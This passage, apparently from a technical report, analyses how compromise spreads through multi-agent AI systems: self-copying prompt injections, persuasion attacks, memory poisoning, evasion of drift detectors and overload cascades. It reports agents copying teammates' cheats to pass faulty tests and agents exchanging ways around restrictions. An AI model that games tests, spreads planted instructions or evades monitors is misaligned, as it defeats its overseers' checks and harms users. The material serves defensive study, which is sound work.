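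Shared memory makes the trade-off more severe. Most of the notes that the customer-service agents share would derive from what customers wrote. A strict provenance rule that kept all such notes away from the agents' planners would prevent a malicious customer from using them to plant an instruction, but it would also prevent the agents from using them to adapt their plans, which was the reason for sharing the memory.

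## How a compromise spreads from agent to agent

An attacker who compromises one agent may be able to reach others through it. In contagion, an agent passes a state, such as a false belief or a planted instruction, to the agents it is linked to. It also keeps the state, so the number of compromised agents can grow. In an overload, by contrast, a part fails and its work moves to its neighbours, which may then fail too.

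Contagion also differs from a common cause. If fifty agents misbehave after reading the same poisoned web page, the compromise hasn't passed between them, and cutting the links between them won't help. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, break contagion into communication, in which the compromised state reaches another agent, and adoption, in which that agent acts on it. The spread continues only if the second agent then passes the state on.

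### The epidemic threshold

Suppose that in each time step a compromised agent passes the compromise to each clean neighbour with probability q, and the defender cleans each compromised agent with probability c. Cleaning gives no immunity, so an agent can be compromised again.

There are two ways for agent i to be compromised at the next step. Either it already was and the defender missed it, or a neighbour passed the compromise on. If pᵢ is the probability that agent i is compromised now, then

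pᵢ at the next step ≤ (1 − c)pᵢ + q × (the sum of pⱼ over i's neighbours)

The right-hand side is an upper limit because it double-counts some cases, such as two neighbours passing on the compromise at once. We can write all these inequalities together by using a matrix A that has a 1 for each linked pair of agents and a 0 everywhere else:

p at the next step ≤ [(1 − c)I + qA]p

Here p is the list of all the probabilities and I is the identity matrix, which leaves p unchanged. Applying the matrix in brackets again and again eventually multiplies p by the same factor each time, the matrix's largest eigenvalue. That factor is 1 − c + qλ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A. The compromise dies out if the factor is below 1, which means

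λ < c/q

If every agent has d links, λ is d. If some agents have many more links than others, λ is higher than the average number of links per agent. For example, if a hub is linked to 100 agents that have no other links, the average is just under two links per agent, but λ is 10.

The condition fails once q/c reaches 1/λ, which is called the epidemic threshold. Above this threshold, a compromise can persist. In this model, any finite network eventually becomes free of the compromise by chance, but that can take so long that the compromise is effectively permanent.

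This explains Xu's example of two networks that can each clear an infection until someone joins them. Every agent in a network is linked to every other, so λ is one less than the number of agents. If c is 0.6 and q is 0.01, the limit is 60. Two separate networks of 50 agents each have a λ of 49, and the expected number of compromised agents falls by at least 11 per cent per step. If we link all 100 agents to one another without changing c or q, λ becomes 99. A small outbreak then grows by about 39 per cent per step at first and levels off with roughly 30 of the 100 agents compromised.

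The same result is often stated using the reproduction number R, the average number of agents that each compromised agent compromises early in an outbreak. When all agents have the same number of links, R is qλ/c, or about 0.82 for each separate network and 1.65 for the joined one. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts from one agent causes about 1/(1 − R) infections in total, including the first. This is about 5.5 for each separate network, so an outbreak can still do some damage in a network below the threshold.

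The owner can allow some links between the two networks. If each agent has k links to the other network instead of 50, λ is 49 + k, so up to ten links per agent are safe. But Xu assumes that joining the networks leaves c and q unchanged. If the team that used to clean one network now has to clean both, c might fall to 0.3. The limit would then be 30, and even a separate network of 50 agents would exceed it, since its λ is 49.

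### Prompts that copy themselves

A compromise usually spreads between language-model agents as text. A self-spreading prompt injection makes an agent do something for the attacker and put a copy of the injection where another agent will read it.

Early experiments showed that a compromise could spread from agent to agent. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu and colleagues placed one adversarial image in the memory of a single simulated agent, and it spread as the agents interacted in pairs. The paper's full title refers to a million agents. If every carrier infects a new partner in each round, the number of carriers doubles each time and grows from one to a million in 20 rounds. Lee and Tiwari did something similar with text in *Prompt Infection* (2024). *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) reports that their attack succeeded over 80 per cent of the time with GPT-4o in causing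 harmful actions such as leaking data and creating scams. Both experiments used models that are now long out of date.

In 2025 Peigné and colleagues tested defences against malicious instructions that spread through several agents in turn. One defence, a "vaccine", planted a memory in the agent of having handled a malicious instruction safely. Wu and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that defences that reduce the spread can also impair collaboration, hence its title, *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. An agent that has learned to distrust unusual requests will presumably refuse some legitimate ones.

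Later results suggest that a compromise can spread among some models with little help. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread because the agents that adopt them persuade others. They gave one member of a six-agent coding team a belief and a drive to spread it. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a love of whales, spread more easily. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune.

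Ideas also passed along chains of agents that met briefly and then lost everything except their files. If an idea has probability p of being passed on at each meeting, it tends to spread exponentially when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. For example, an idea that is passed on in a fifth of meetings needs more than five meetings per infected agent. This is the same reproduction-number condition, with the number of meetings in place of λ/c.

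### Measured rates of spread

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how a compromise spreads between assistants connected only by the files their users share. Each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory. An assistant that read an infected file might store the attacker's goal in its memory and later write it into a new file. The researchers ran 36 test workflows with 3 to 12 people each, and every run began with one infected file.

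| Model | Share of assistants that took on the goal | Chance of taking it on after reading an infected file | Chance that a chain continues for another hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 69% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 94% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 98% |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, half of the surviving chains died out every two hops. Many of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's chains stopped only because the simulation ended, and the last column corrects for this. Spread was limited mainly because only 18 to 55 per cent of clean assistants' reads, depending on the model, were of infected files.

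In larger simulations with 30 people and three infected files, the attack reached between 60 and 100 per cent of the assistants. Assistants infected early passed the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. This average, called the reproduction number, later fell below 1 as clean assistants ran out.

These rates come from a strong attack against weak defences. The researchers used an automated search to tune the attack separately for each model, and a server run by the attacker helped keep the copies intact. All the assistants in a run used the same model, and the software around them didn't check what they wrote to memory. An off-the-shelf classifier that screened memory entries would have flagged every infected entry from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless entries that resembled instructions. Blocking connections to unapproved servers would have cut off the attacker's server.

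Much higher reproduction numbers come from projections. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects a value of 21 to 32. It uses attack success rates from experiments, but assumes that each agent has five active contacts and that only 5 per cent of infections are cleared per cycle. The paper also includes a clearance rate of 50 per cent, which gives a range of about 1.6 to 2.4 with the same formula. Whether the worm appears unstoppable or manageable therefore depends mostly on how often people are assumed to clean their agents.

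Wu and colleagues measured adoption separately from communication. They gave agents 20 tasks in which the previous agent's work was about to end in a prohibited action, and told them to continue. Across four model set-ups, the agents carried out the prohibited action in 40 to 95 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 5 per cent on normal tasks. Some models also carried out the action when asked directly, so the inherited work does not explain all of these cases. Inheriting the half-finished work raised the rate by 5 to 45 percentage points over direct requests.

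An audit of communication in public set-ups for testing agents found that, in one of them, two containers meant to run separate tasks could exchange data over Docker's default network. An owner who calculates λ from the official communication diagram would miss this link. The experiments did not include an outbreak that started and spread by itself, and no one has measured contact and recovery rates in deployed systems.

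### Persuasion and the Friedkin-Johnsen model

An attacker can also use persuasion. Samira Abedini explains in idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026) that the attacking agent keeps arguing for one position through the normal channels until the other agents change their assessments, without taking them over or changing their instructions.

Whether an agent is compromised is a yes-or-no matter in the epidemic model, but persuasion comes in degrees. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, use a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people influence one another's opinions. Let b be an agent's current belief in some answer, between 0 and 1, and let s be the belief it started with. In each round the agent updates its belief as follows:

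b at the next round = g × s + (1 − g) × [k × b + (1 − k) × m]

Here m is the average of the beliefs of the agent's neighbours, weighted by how much the agent trusts each neighbour. The stubbornness g is the pull of the agent's starting belief, and k is the weight the agent gives to its own current belief relative to its neighbours' beliefs.

Suppose agent A is an attacker who never moves from 1. Agent B starts at 0, listens only to A, and divides the remaining weight equally between A's belief and its own current one, so k is 1/2. The formula becomes

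b at the next round = (1 − g) × (b + 1)/2

If B's stubbornness is 0.2, its belief goes from 0 to 0.4, then 0.56, then 0.62, and settles at 0.67. If B's stubbornness is 0.6, its belief settles at 0.25. For a stubbornness of g, the belief settles at (1 − g)/(1 + g), so an agent with no stubbornness ends up agreeing with the attacker completely.

The formula gives the same answer if A is right and B is wrong, so making every agent stubborn is a poor defence. It would protect them from a lying agent but also stop them from learning from a better-informed one.

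Persuasion has no threshold in this model, since an attacker with any weight has some effect. But the attacker has to keep going to sustain the effect. If A leaves, a B with any stubbornness drifts back towards 0, whereas infected agents can go on infecting each other after the first one leaves.

An attacker's influence also depends on its position. The predictions below give the weight of the attacker's opinion in the average final belief of six agents, five of which have B's lower stubbornness of 0.2 and trust all their neighbours equally. The test results are averages over six language models.

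| Position of the attacker | Predicted weight in the final belief | Attack success in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 72% | 65% |
| Any member, when all are linked | 40% | 33% |
| Outer member of a star | 29% | 24% |

Only the order of the positions can be compared between the two columns, because the columns measure different things and the stubbornness of 0.2 is an example. Abedini and colleagues prove that the order is the same for any group of three or more in which the agents have some susceptibility to their peers and give the attacker the same weight in each arrangement. An attacker at the hub has so much influence because the other agents hear from nobody else. Adding honest agents dilutes the attacker's weight in other positions, but at the hub that weight never falls below what each honest agent concedes to the attacker, which is 67 per cent in this example.

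In the tests, groups of four to eight agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and rated how likely each answer was. The attacker had to defend a wrong answer. Attack success was the share of honest agents that switched from the right answer to a wrong one, counting only questions that all of them got right without an attacker.

The model fitted the agents' reported beliefs well, accounting for 85 to 98 per cent of the variation. When the researchers fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, it still accounted for 77 to 97 per cent. This is a real success, but beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, so the last few rounds are similar to the earlier ones and easier to predict.

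As a defence, the researchers had the system's owner score each agent's trustworthiness on questions with known answers. The owner attached the scores to the agents' messages and told the agents to give more weight to agents with higher scores. One version set the scores in a ten-question warm-up and then froze them. Another also updated them on a random fifth of later questions. The researchers then tried an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly and started lying afterwards.

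| Model | Attack success with no defence | Warm-up only | Warm-up only, attacker games it | Warm-up and random checks, attacker games it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Frozen trust scores made the cleverer attacker much more damaging, because the other agents had instructions to believe it. Random checks undid most of this damage, but in three of the five models the attacker still did better than with no trust scores. The test gave the attacker an advantage by assuming it knew which questions belonged to the warm-up. However, a more patient attacker could answer nearly everything correctly and lie only about the decision it was targeting, which random checks would rarely catch.

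### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Bad behaviour can also spread without an attacker. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test, and an honest agent could fail the test or report it. Agents in teams could read the code their teammates had submitted, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

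Of the agents whose record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record showed only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect, because a team in which nobody has cheated may be working on a problem that offers little temptation to cheat. In a cleaner experiment, Vaid changed only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used for most of the results, and from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

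The baseline was 44 per cent, but the model cheated only 7 per cent of the time when working alone. Most of the difference came from one sentence, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents given that sentence and working alone, 30 cheated. So the first case can also happen without an attacker.

Rejecting a cheat didn't always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still copied the approach. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, but the record also shows them a method that passes the test. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record hadn't yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if it had already labelled the cheat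 as accepted.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over four rounds. When planted honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

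Contagion explains only part of that gap. In a separate experiment, agents that saw six honest teammates fail the test cheated 14 per cent of the time, although they had no cheat to copy. Such agents could start new clusters of cheating, and the same frustrating problem would then affect a whole neighbourhood. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem that the networks worked on. All the network results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

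Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites, including a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there. In some of the posts, agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions. Wu and colleagues point out that a shared message board doesn't show whether the agents told each other about it, found it independently or started from the same inputs.

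Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data, as described earlier, would not obviously help against this kind of spread. An agent has good reason to read its teammates' code, and that code can influence the agent without containing an instruction.

### When the rates don't stay fixed

Messages between agents change as they travel, which the epidemic model's constant rates do not capture. When Papadopoulos and colleagues passed ideas along chains of up to ten hops, many became milder. For example, a message about the dominance of American technology became a discussion of the Linux software that the agents were running on. The messages kept spreading at a roughly constant rate as they became less harmful, so a model that counted infected agents would have overstated the damage.

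An agent can also take on an attacker's goal but be unlikely to pass it on. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 98 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistants took on the goal, but only 71 per cent also kept enough of the instructions to spread it.

Repeated exposure also adds less risk than the model assumes. In Vaid's experiment, seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17 to 58 per cent. If every cheat in view were a separate chance of infection, three would raise it to about 89 per cent, but the observed rate was 68 per cent. Some combinations of agent and problem seem to resist infection however many examples the agent sees. For these, the model exaggerates the danger of having many infected neighbours.

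A single average rate also doesn't show how widely sources of infection differ. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53 per cent of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most infectious 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of transmissions. One file caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run and was still infecting new readers after 41 time steps. Wiping an assistant's memory did not end the outbreak, because the assistant could read an infected file again. An analyst should therefore count files as members of the network. If their cleaning rate is zero, the compromise stays in the system however carefully the owner cleans the agents.

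Attackers' adaptation is the more serious problem. Finding an attack that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 test jobs. A search against Grok 4.6 stopped after 571 jobs because of its cost. About a fifth of attacks were surviving a second hop, but Luna had looked similarly resistant at a comparable stage. A low measured rate may just mean that nobody has searched for long enough. Defenders adapt too, and models in which attack and defence respond to each other can behave chaotically. Yang and colleagues note that many tests keep a system's membership, links and permissions fixed for a whole run, although deployed systems can change all of these while they work.

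The threshold can still give a guarantee if the owner uses worst-case values instead of measured averages. Suppose an attacker finds a message that no agent ever resists. The spreading rate q then equals the chance that an agent reads a given neighbour's output in a given step, which the owner can control. If the owner keeps that chance at or below 0.1 and restores each agent and its files from a clean copy with probability 0.5 per step, the limit on λ is 5. A network in which no agent reads from more than four others stays below this limit, whatever the message says.

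This works only if the restoration doesn't depend on detecting the compromise, since a stealthy message would otherwise lower c. It also needs a clean copy that the attacker can't reach, and a limit on links that still applies when agents create new agents. But each restoration also erases whatever the agent has learned since the clean copy was made.

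## How overload and dependence on hubs bring a system down

An attacker can bring down parts of a system without reaching them. In an overload cascade, or cascade by load transfer, a failed server's work moves to the other servers and may make them fail too. Cleaning those servers, as one would to stop a contagion, does not help, because their only problem is too much work.

### Five servers

Suppose five servers share 300 requests a minute equally, so each handles 60. A server fails if its load exceeds its capacity, which is 100 for A, 70 for B, 85 for C, 110 for D and 130 for E. An attacker takes A offline.

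| Servers still running | Load on each | Servers that fail next |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, E | 75 | B |
| C, D, E | 100 | C |
| D, E | 150 | D and E |

The attacker attacked only one server, but all five are down. The other four could have handled 395 requests a minute between them, so the system had enough total capacity. It collapsed because it split the load equally and B was slightly too small for its share. If B could have handled 75 requests a minute, the cascade would not have started. The owner could also have prevented it by turning away 20 requests a minute, which would have left each of the four servers with 70 and saved the other 280 requests.

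An attacker who can't take A offline can get the same result by sending 51 extra requests a minute. Each server then receives just over 70 requests a minute, so B fails first and the rest follow.

### What a simulated power grid can show

Behzadan and Munir's power-grid score of 1/3, discussed earlier, comes from a cascade of this kind. Their simulated grid is a standard test network with 24 buses (the points where lines meet), 38 transmission lines and 10 generating units. When a line's load reaches its capacity, the line fails and its load splits equally among its neighbours. An attacking program cut lines one at a time, learning by trial and error which to choose. Over 100 runs, three chosen cuts led to an average of 8.6 line outages, or 23 per cent of the total.

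"Collapse" here means only that eight or more lines failed, a target the researchers set in advance, and the result doesn't measure how many customers lost power. The simulation shows that, under its load rule, a few well-chosen cuts can cause several further failures. Researchers could also use it to compare two designs for the same grid. It can't predict how many cuts a real grid would survive, because real electricity redistributes over all the remaining paths according to physical laws, and operators can disconnect some customers to relieve the lines.

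The predictions of simple overload models also depend heavily on how much spare capacity the models assume. According to the survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), Kim and Motter found that more than 94 per cent of capacity was free in a router-level map of the Internet, mainly because traffic fluctuates so much. Such a router could carry about 17 times its average load. A model that gave each router a margin of 20 per cent would predict cascades that wouldn't happen in this network, at least outside its busiest moments.

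### Random failures and chosen targets

A hub is a part that many others depend on. In a star of ten nodes, for example, nine outer nodes connect only through the one in the middle. If one node fails at random, there is a one in ten chance that it is the hub, and losing the hub cuts the other nine off from each other. An attacker who knows the layout can target the hub every time, as with the two-hub drone network described earlier.

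A second hub, linked to all the same outer nodes, would force the attacker to remove two nodes, but only if each hub can carry the whole load alone. If both normally run at 60 per cent of capacity, losing one puts 120 per cent on the other, which then fails too, so removing one hub is still enough to bring the system down.

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, studied the same contrast in large networks. They simulated two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, most nodes had a similar number of links. The second was "scale-free", meaning that most nodes had few links and a handful had very many. They grew it by adding nodes one at a time, each more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. They also tested a map of the Internet and a sample of the web. The table gives the share of nodes they had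 to remove before each network broke into small pieces.

| Network | Random removal | Most connected removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Similar numbers of links | 28% | 28% |
| Scale-free | No clear breaking point | 18% |
| Internet map, 6,209 nodes | Survived high rates | 3% |
| Web sample, 325,729 pages | Survived high rates | 6.7% |

Removing the most connected 5 per cent of the scale-free network's nodes doubled the average distance between the remaining nodes, well before the network reached its breaking point. Removing 5 per cent at random left that distance unchanged. Researchers call this combination "robust yet fragile".

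### Does the Internet have such hubs?

Albert and colleagues concluded that attackers could exploit the Internet's uneven pattern of links. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, replied that a network can have this pattern without having hubs in the middle. They drew several small networks that had the same number of nodes with each number of links, but connected the nodes differently. In one, the best-connected nodes connected the rest of the network. In another, they were at the edge, where each served many local users, and a core of routers with few but fast links joined the regions. Removing a well-connected node from the second network cut off only its own users.

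Engineers have good reasons to build edge-heavy networks. A router can handle only so much traffic, so the more links it has, the less each can carry, and long links are expensive. In the comparison, the edge-heavy network carried about 118 times as much traffic as the hub-centred one. Abilene, an American academic network whose exact layout was public, had a sparse mesh of fast routers in 11 cities and no central hubs. Doyle and colleagues found the same general pattern in commercial networks.

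Their objection concerns routers, whereas the Internet map of 2000 showed links between whole networks, such as those of Internet providers. *Compact Routing on Internet-Like Graphs* treats the uneven pattern as almost certain at that level. But removing 3 per cent of the nodes on that map would mean disabling nearly 190 entire networks, a much larger undertaking than destroying a few machines.

The argument about targeted removal therefore holds for any system that routes everything through a few parts, but counting links is a poor way to find those parts. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology*, which simulated overload attacks on three maps of links between networks, also found that the distribution of links wasn't enough to determine how robust a network was. An analyst has to ask what would stop working if a given part disappeared.

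Doyle and colleagues think the Internet's real fragility is to components that "fail on", meaning they keep running but misuse the protocols, as in worms, spam and denial-of-service attacks. The protocols cope much better with components that "fail off", meaning they disappear, because traffic can route around them. Adding spare routers doesn't protect against components that fail on.

### Systems tuned to expected shocks

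Fragility can also come from good design. Suppose an owner has ten trees in a row and can dig one ditch to stop a fire. Nine sparks in ten land on the leftmost tree and the rest land on the rightmost. A ditch after the first tree gives the lowest average loss:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 trees

A row with a ditch in the middle would lose five trees in every fire. But an arsonist would light the rightmost tree, and the optimised row would then lose nine trees instead of five. If somebody fills in the ditch, either row loses all ten.

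Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, studied a larger version of this problem, with trees on a grid of 32 by 32 plots. They planted trees one at a time, each where it would most increase the number expected to survive a spark. The resulting forests were dense, with firebreaks concentrated where sparks were likely, and on average trees still stood on over 90 per cent of the plots after a spark. In a randomly planted forest that dense, a single fire would burn most of the trees. But the designed forests were extremely sensitive to conditions they weren't designed for. One misplaced tree in a firebreak let fire through. When sparks were spread evenly over a forest designed for sparks clustered around one area, large fires became more common than small ones.

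The model explains why a good record against accidents is weak evidence about attacks. Those accidents shaped the design, while an attacker looks for what it doesn't protect against. Carlson and Doyle say that the model doesn't represent any specific system, so it can't show how fragile a given grid or market is. The usual remedy for this kind of fragility is to give up some performance for a margin of safety. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* proposes designing to avoid total ruin, which makes a system more robust than full optimisation does. The ditch in the middle is a crude example. With it, the forest does much worse on average but never loses more than half its trees unless someone fills in the ditch.

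### The 2010 Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones index lost almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, most of it within minutes. Prices had been unsteady all day because of economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the futures regulator, the CFTC.

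At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the sale was apparently meant to protect the investor against a fall in shares it owned, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and soon passed them on to one another in what the regulators called "hot potato" trading. The E-mini price fell by 3 per cent in minutes. Traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the fall to share prices.

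At 2:45 an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. By then a second crisis had begun in individual shares. Many participants withdrew, and some securities traded at absurd prices, according to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, which outlines the official findings.

The load in this cascade was the pressure to sell, and each buyer who withdrew left more of it to the others. The selling program made this worse because it tied its sales to trading volume. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, it would try to sell 18,000, although no new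 buyers had arrived.

The regulators named the large sale as the main trigger, but Chilton saw "no one culprit". Press reports identified the seller as Waddell & Reed. The firm replied that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and hadn't intended to disrupt the market (CNNMoney, *SEC CFTC flash crash*, 2010). Other explanations for the crash include deliberate manipulation.

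The role of the fast traders is also disputed. In an early version of their study, Kirilenko, Kyle and their two colleagues concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made prices more volatile. A later version, which uses records of individual trades, reports that the most active fast traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This suggests they didn't panic, at least in the E-mini. They may still have deepened the fall, because a fixed rule that is harmless on a calm day can do damage on a bad one. The five servers above also followed the same rule throughout. All four researchers behind the early version worked for or advised the CFTC, which co-wrote the official findings, so the study and those findings aren't fully independent. It's also impossible to rerun the afternoon without the fast traders to see how far prices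 would have fallen.

### Hubs in teams of AI agents

The most obvious hub in a team of AI agents is an orchestrator that assigns all the work, but a tool or memory that every agent uses is also a hub. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) argues that links, routing rules and memory sharing determine how quickly a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain. A model provider can be a hub too, even though it doesn't appear in a diagram of which agents exchange messages. If five agents never exchange a message but all call the same model, they will all stop when it goes offline.

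Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, measured how much the layout of a team of agents matters when messages fail. In over 29,000 runs, they had agents carry out 100 tasks, such as shopping on a website or repairing software. In most runs, they deliberately dropped, delayed or altered a message.

| Layout | Route from the worker's evidence to the decision | Success with faults |
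|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Through a verifier | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | To a supervisor, which checks it and decides | 3.2% |
| "Flat" | Through a verifier, with a copy sent directly to the decision-maker | 53.0% |

The difference comes almost entirely from the extra copy. Five of the six faults in the main test hit the worker's evidence on its way to being checked, and they never affected the copy. When faults hit earlier messages, the layouts differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. Some tasks also required the supporting evidence to arrive, so a run that lost its only copy failed even when the answer was right. The 53 per cent figure is good evidence for sending important information by two routes, but it is little evidence about flat teams in general.

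The second route still helped far more than a better model did. Among 1,408 sets of matched runs, switching to the flat layout turned between 19 and 27 per cent of failures into successes, while switching models did so for at most 4.5 per cent. It also helped if workers could request lost data again, as they often could on website administration tasks. In 110 of these runs where a worker using one particular model lost an observation, 82 received a later copy of the data and 74 of those succeeded, while the other 28 all failed.

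Faults that left a readable message were the hardest to notice. When part of the content was missing, 76 per cent of the resulting failures gave no immediate warning. When the final evidence didn't arrive at all, every failure with a complete record gave an immediate warning. The Internet has similar trouble with parts that fail but keep running. An attacker would presumably rather trim a message than block it. However, Zhou and colleagues injected faults rather than attacks, and an attacker who understood the flat layout would go after both routes or the worker itself.

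The same layout name can mean different things in different studies. *ResMAS* (2026) reports that a hierarchical team was more resilient than a centralised one with the same number of agents and links. In the previous experiment, hierarchical teams did as badly as chains, but they had only one supervisor and one worker, so there was no spare route. *ResMAS* also found that changing the agents' prompts improved resilience considerably, so resilience doesn't depend on layout alone.

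A hub can also protect the other agents. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim in star-shaped teams built with two popular toolkits. The claim reached every agent when planted at the hub, but when planted at an outer agent it reached 9.7 per cent of agents in one toolkit and 15.9 per cent in the other, because the hub seldom passed it on. The experiment tested contagion rather than overload, but the result complicates the case for removing hubs. Adding direct links between the outer agents makes the team less dependent on the hub but also gives a false claim more routes around the hub.

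Model providers are harder to assess because Zhou and colleagues left calls to them out of the fault tests. Customers can arrange a backup provider, but this recreates the problem of the five servers. If one provider handles 60 per cent of all requests and another handles 40 per cent, the second faces two and a half times its usual load when the first goes offline and its customers all switch. A backup plan that would work for one customer may therefore fail when everyone uses it at once.

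Agents that keep retrying can prolong an outage after its cause has gone. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a minute and can handle 1,100. A one-minute outage leaves 1,000 requests waiting, and the service can clear only 100 of them a minute while handling new ones. It needs ten minutes to catch up, or longer if agents resend requests that are still waiting. Limiting retries and rejecting less urgent requests would help.

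Adaptation can create hubs that nobody designed. Albert and colleagues' scale-free network grew hubs because new nodes were more likely to link to well-connected ones. Agents that learn to use whichever tool or colleague worked last time could likewise concentrate their work on a few hubs, and a diagram drawn when the team was set up wouldn't show those hubs.

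## How a system that keeps learning can be steered

An attacker who influences what a system learns from can change its behaviour without breaking into it, and the change can last after the attacker has gone. What the attacker needs to control depends on which part of the system adapts.

| What changes | What an attacker must control | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Some of the training data, observations or rewards | Until more training, or a return to earlier weights, undoes it |
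| Memory | Something the agent reads and then stores | Until someone deletes the entry and any copies |
| The agent's own tools or instructions | Code or advice the agent adopts, or the score it uses to choose between versions | Until someone removes the tool or instruction |
| Behaviour towards other agents | The attacker's own moves, over many encounters | Until the agent learns something different |

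Adjusting to other agents overlaps with the rest, because the agent has to store the adjustment somewhere, usually in its weights or its memory.

### Deception, poisoning and drift

In an example from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads an email that falsely says its user wants all invoices copied to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, which is a one-time deception. An agent that stores the instruction as a preference may leak every later invoice, which is poisoning. The two cases differ because an agent's short-term memory covers the current session, while its long-term memory carries experience into later ones (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *From Thinker to Society*). An owner can therefore test for poisoning by starting a new session without the attacker's text and checking whether the behaviour continues.

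Drift is a similar change with no attacker behind it. A customer-service agent may learn from its own records that refunds bring high ratings, and start offering refunds that nobody requested. It would behave the same way if a dishonest customer had taught it to. To tell drift from an attack, the owner needs to have a record of where each lesson came from, or to rerun the training without the suspect inputs.

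### The slow shift

Suppose a detector flags any value more than 10 above its running average, and the average moves a tenth of the way to each new value. The average starts at 100. An attacker sends 110, which is exactly 10 above, so the detector doesn't flag it and the average rises to 101. The attacker then sends 111, and keeps sending values 10 above the current average. After 50 steps the average is 150, and the detector accepts a value of 160 without having raised an alarm.

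The attack is much weaker if the attacker supplies only a share s of the inputs and the rest are normal values of 100. The expected change in the average at each step is then

s − (1 − s) × (average − 100)/10

Each of the attacker's inputs raises the average by the same amount, but each normal input lowers it more as the average rises. An attacker who supplies half the inputs raises the average by 0.5 per step at first and by 0.25 once it reaches 105, and it levels off at 110. If the attacker supplies a fifth of the inputs, the average rises by 0.2 per step at first and levels off at 102.5. If the attacker's share of the inputs is s, the average levels off at 10 × s/(1 − s) above normal, so an attacker who wants to reach 150 needs five-sixths of the inputs.

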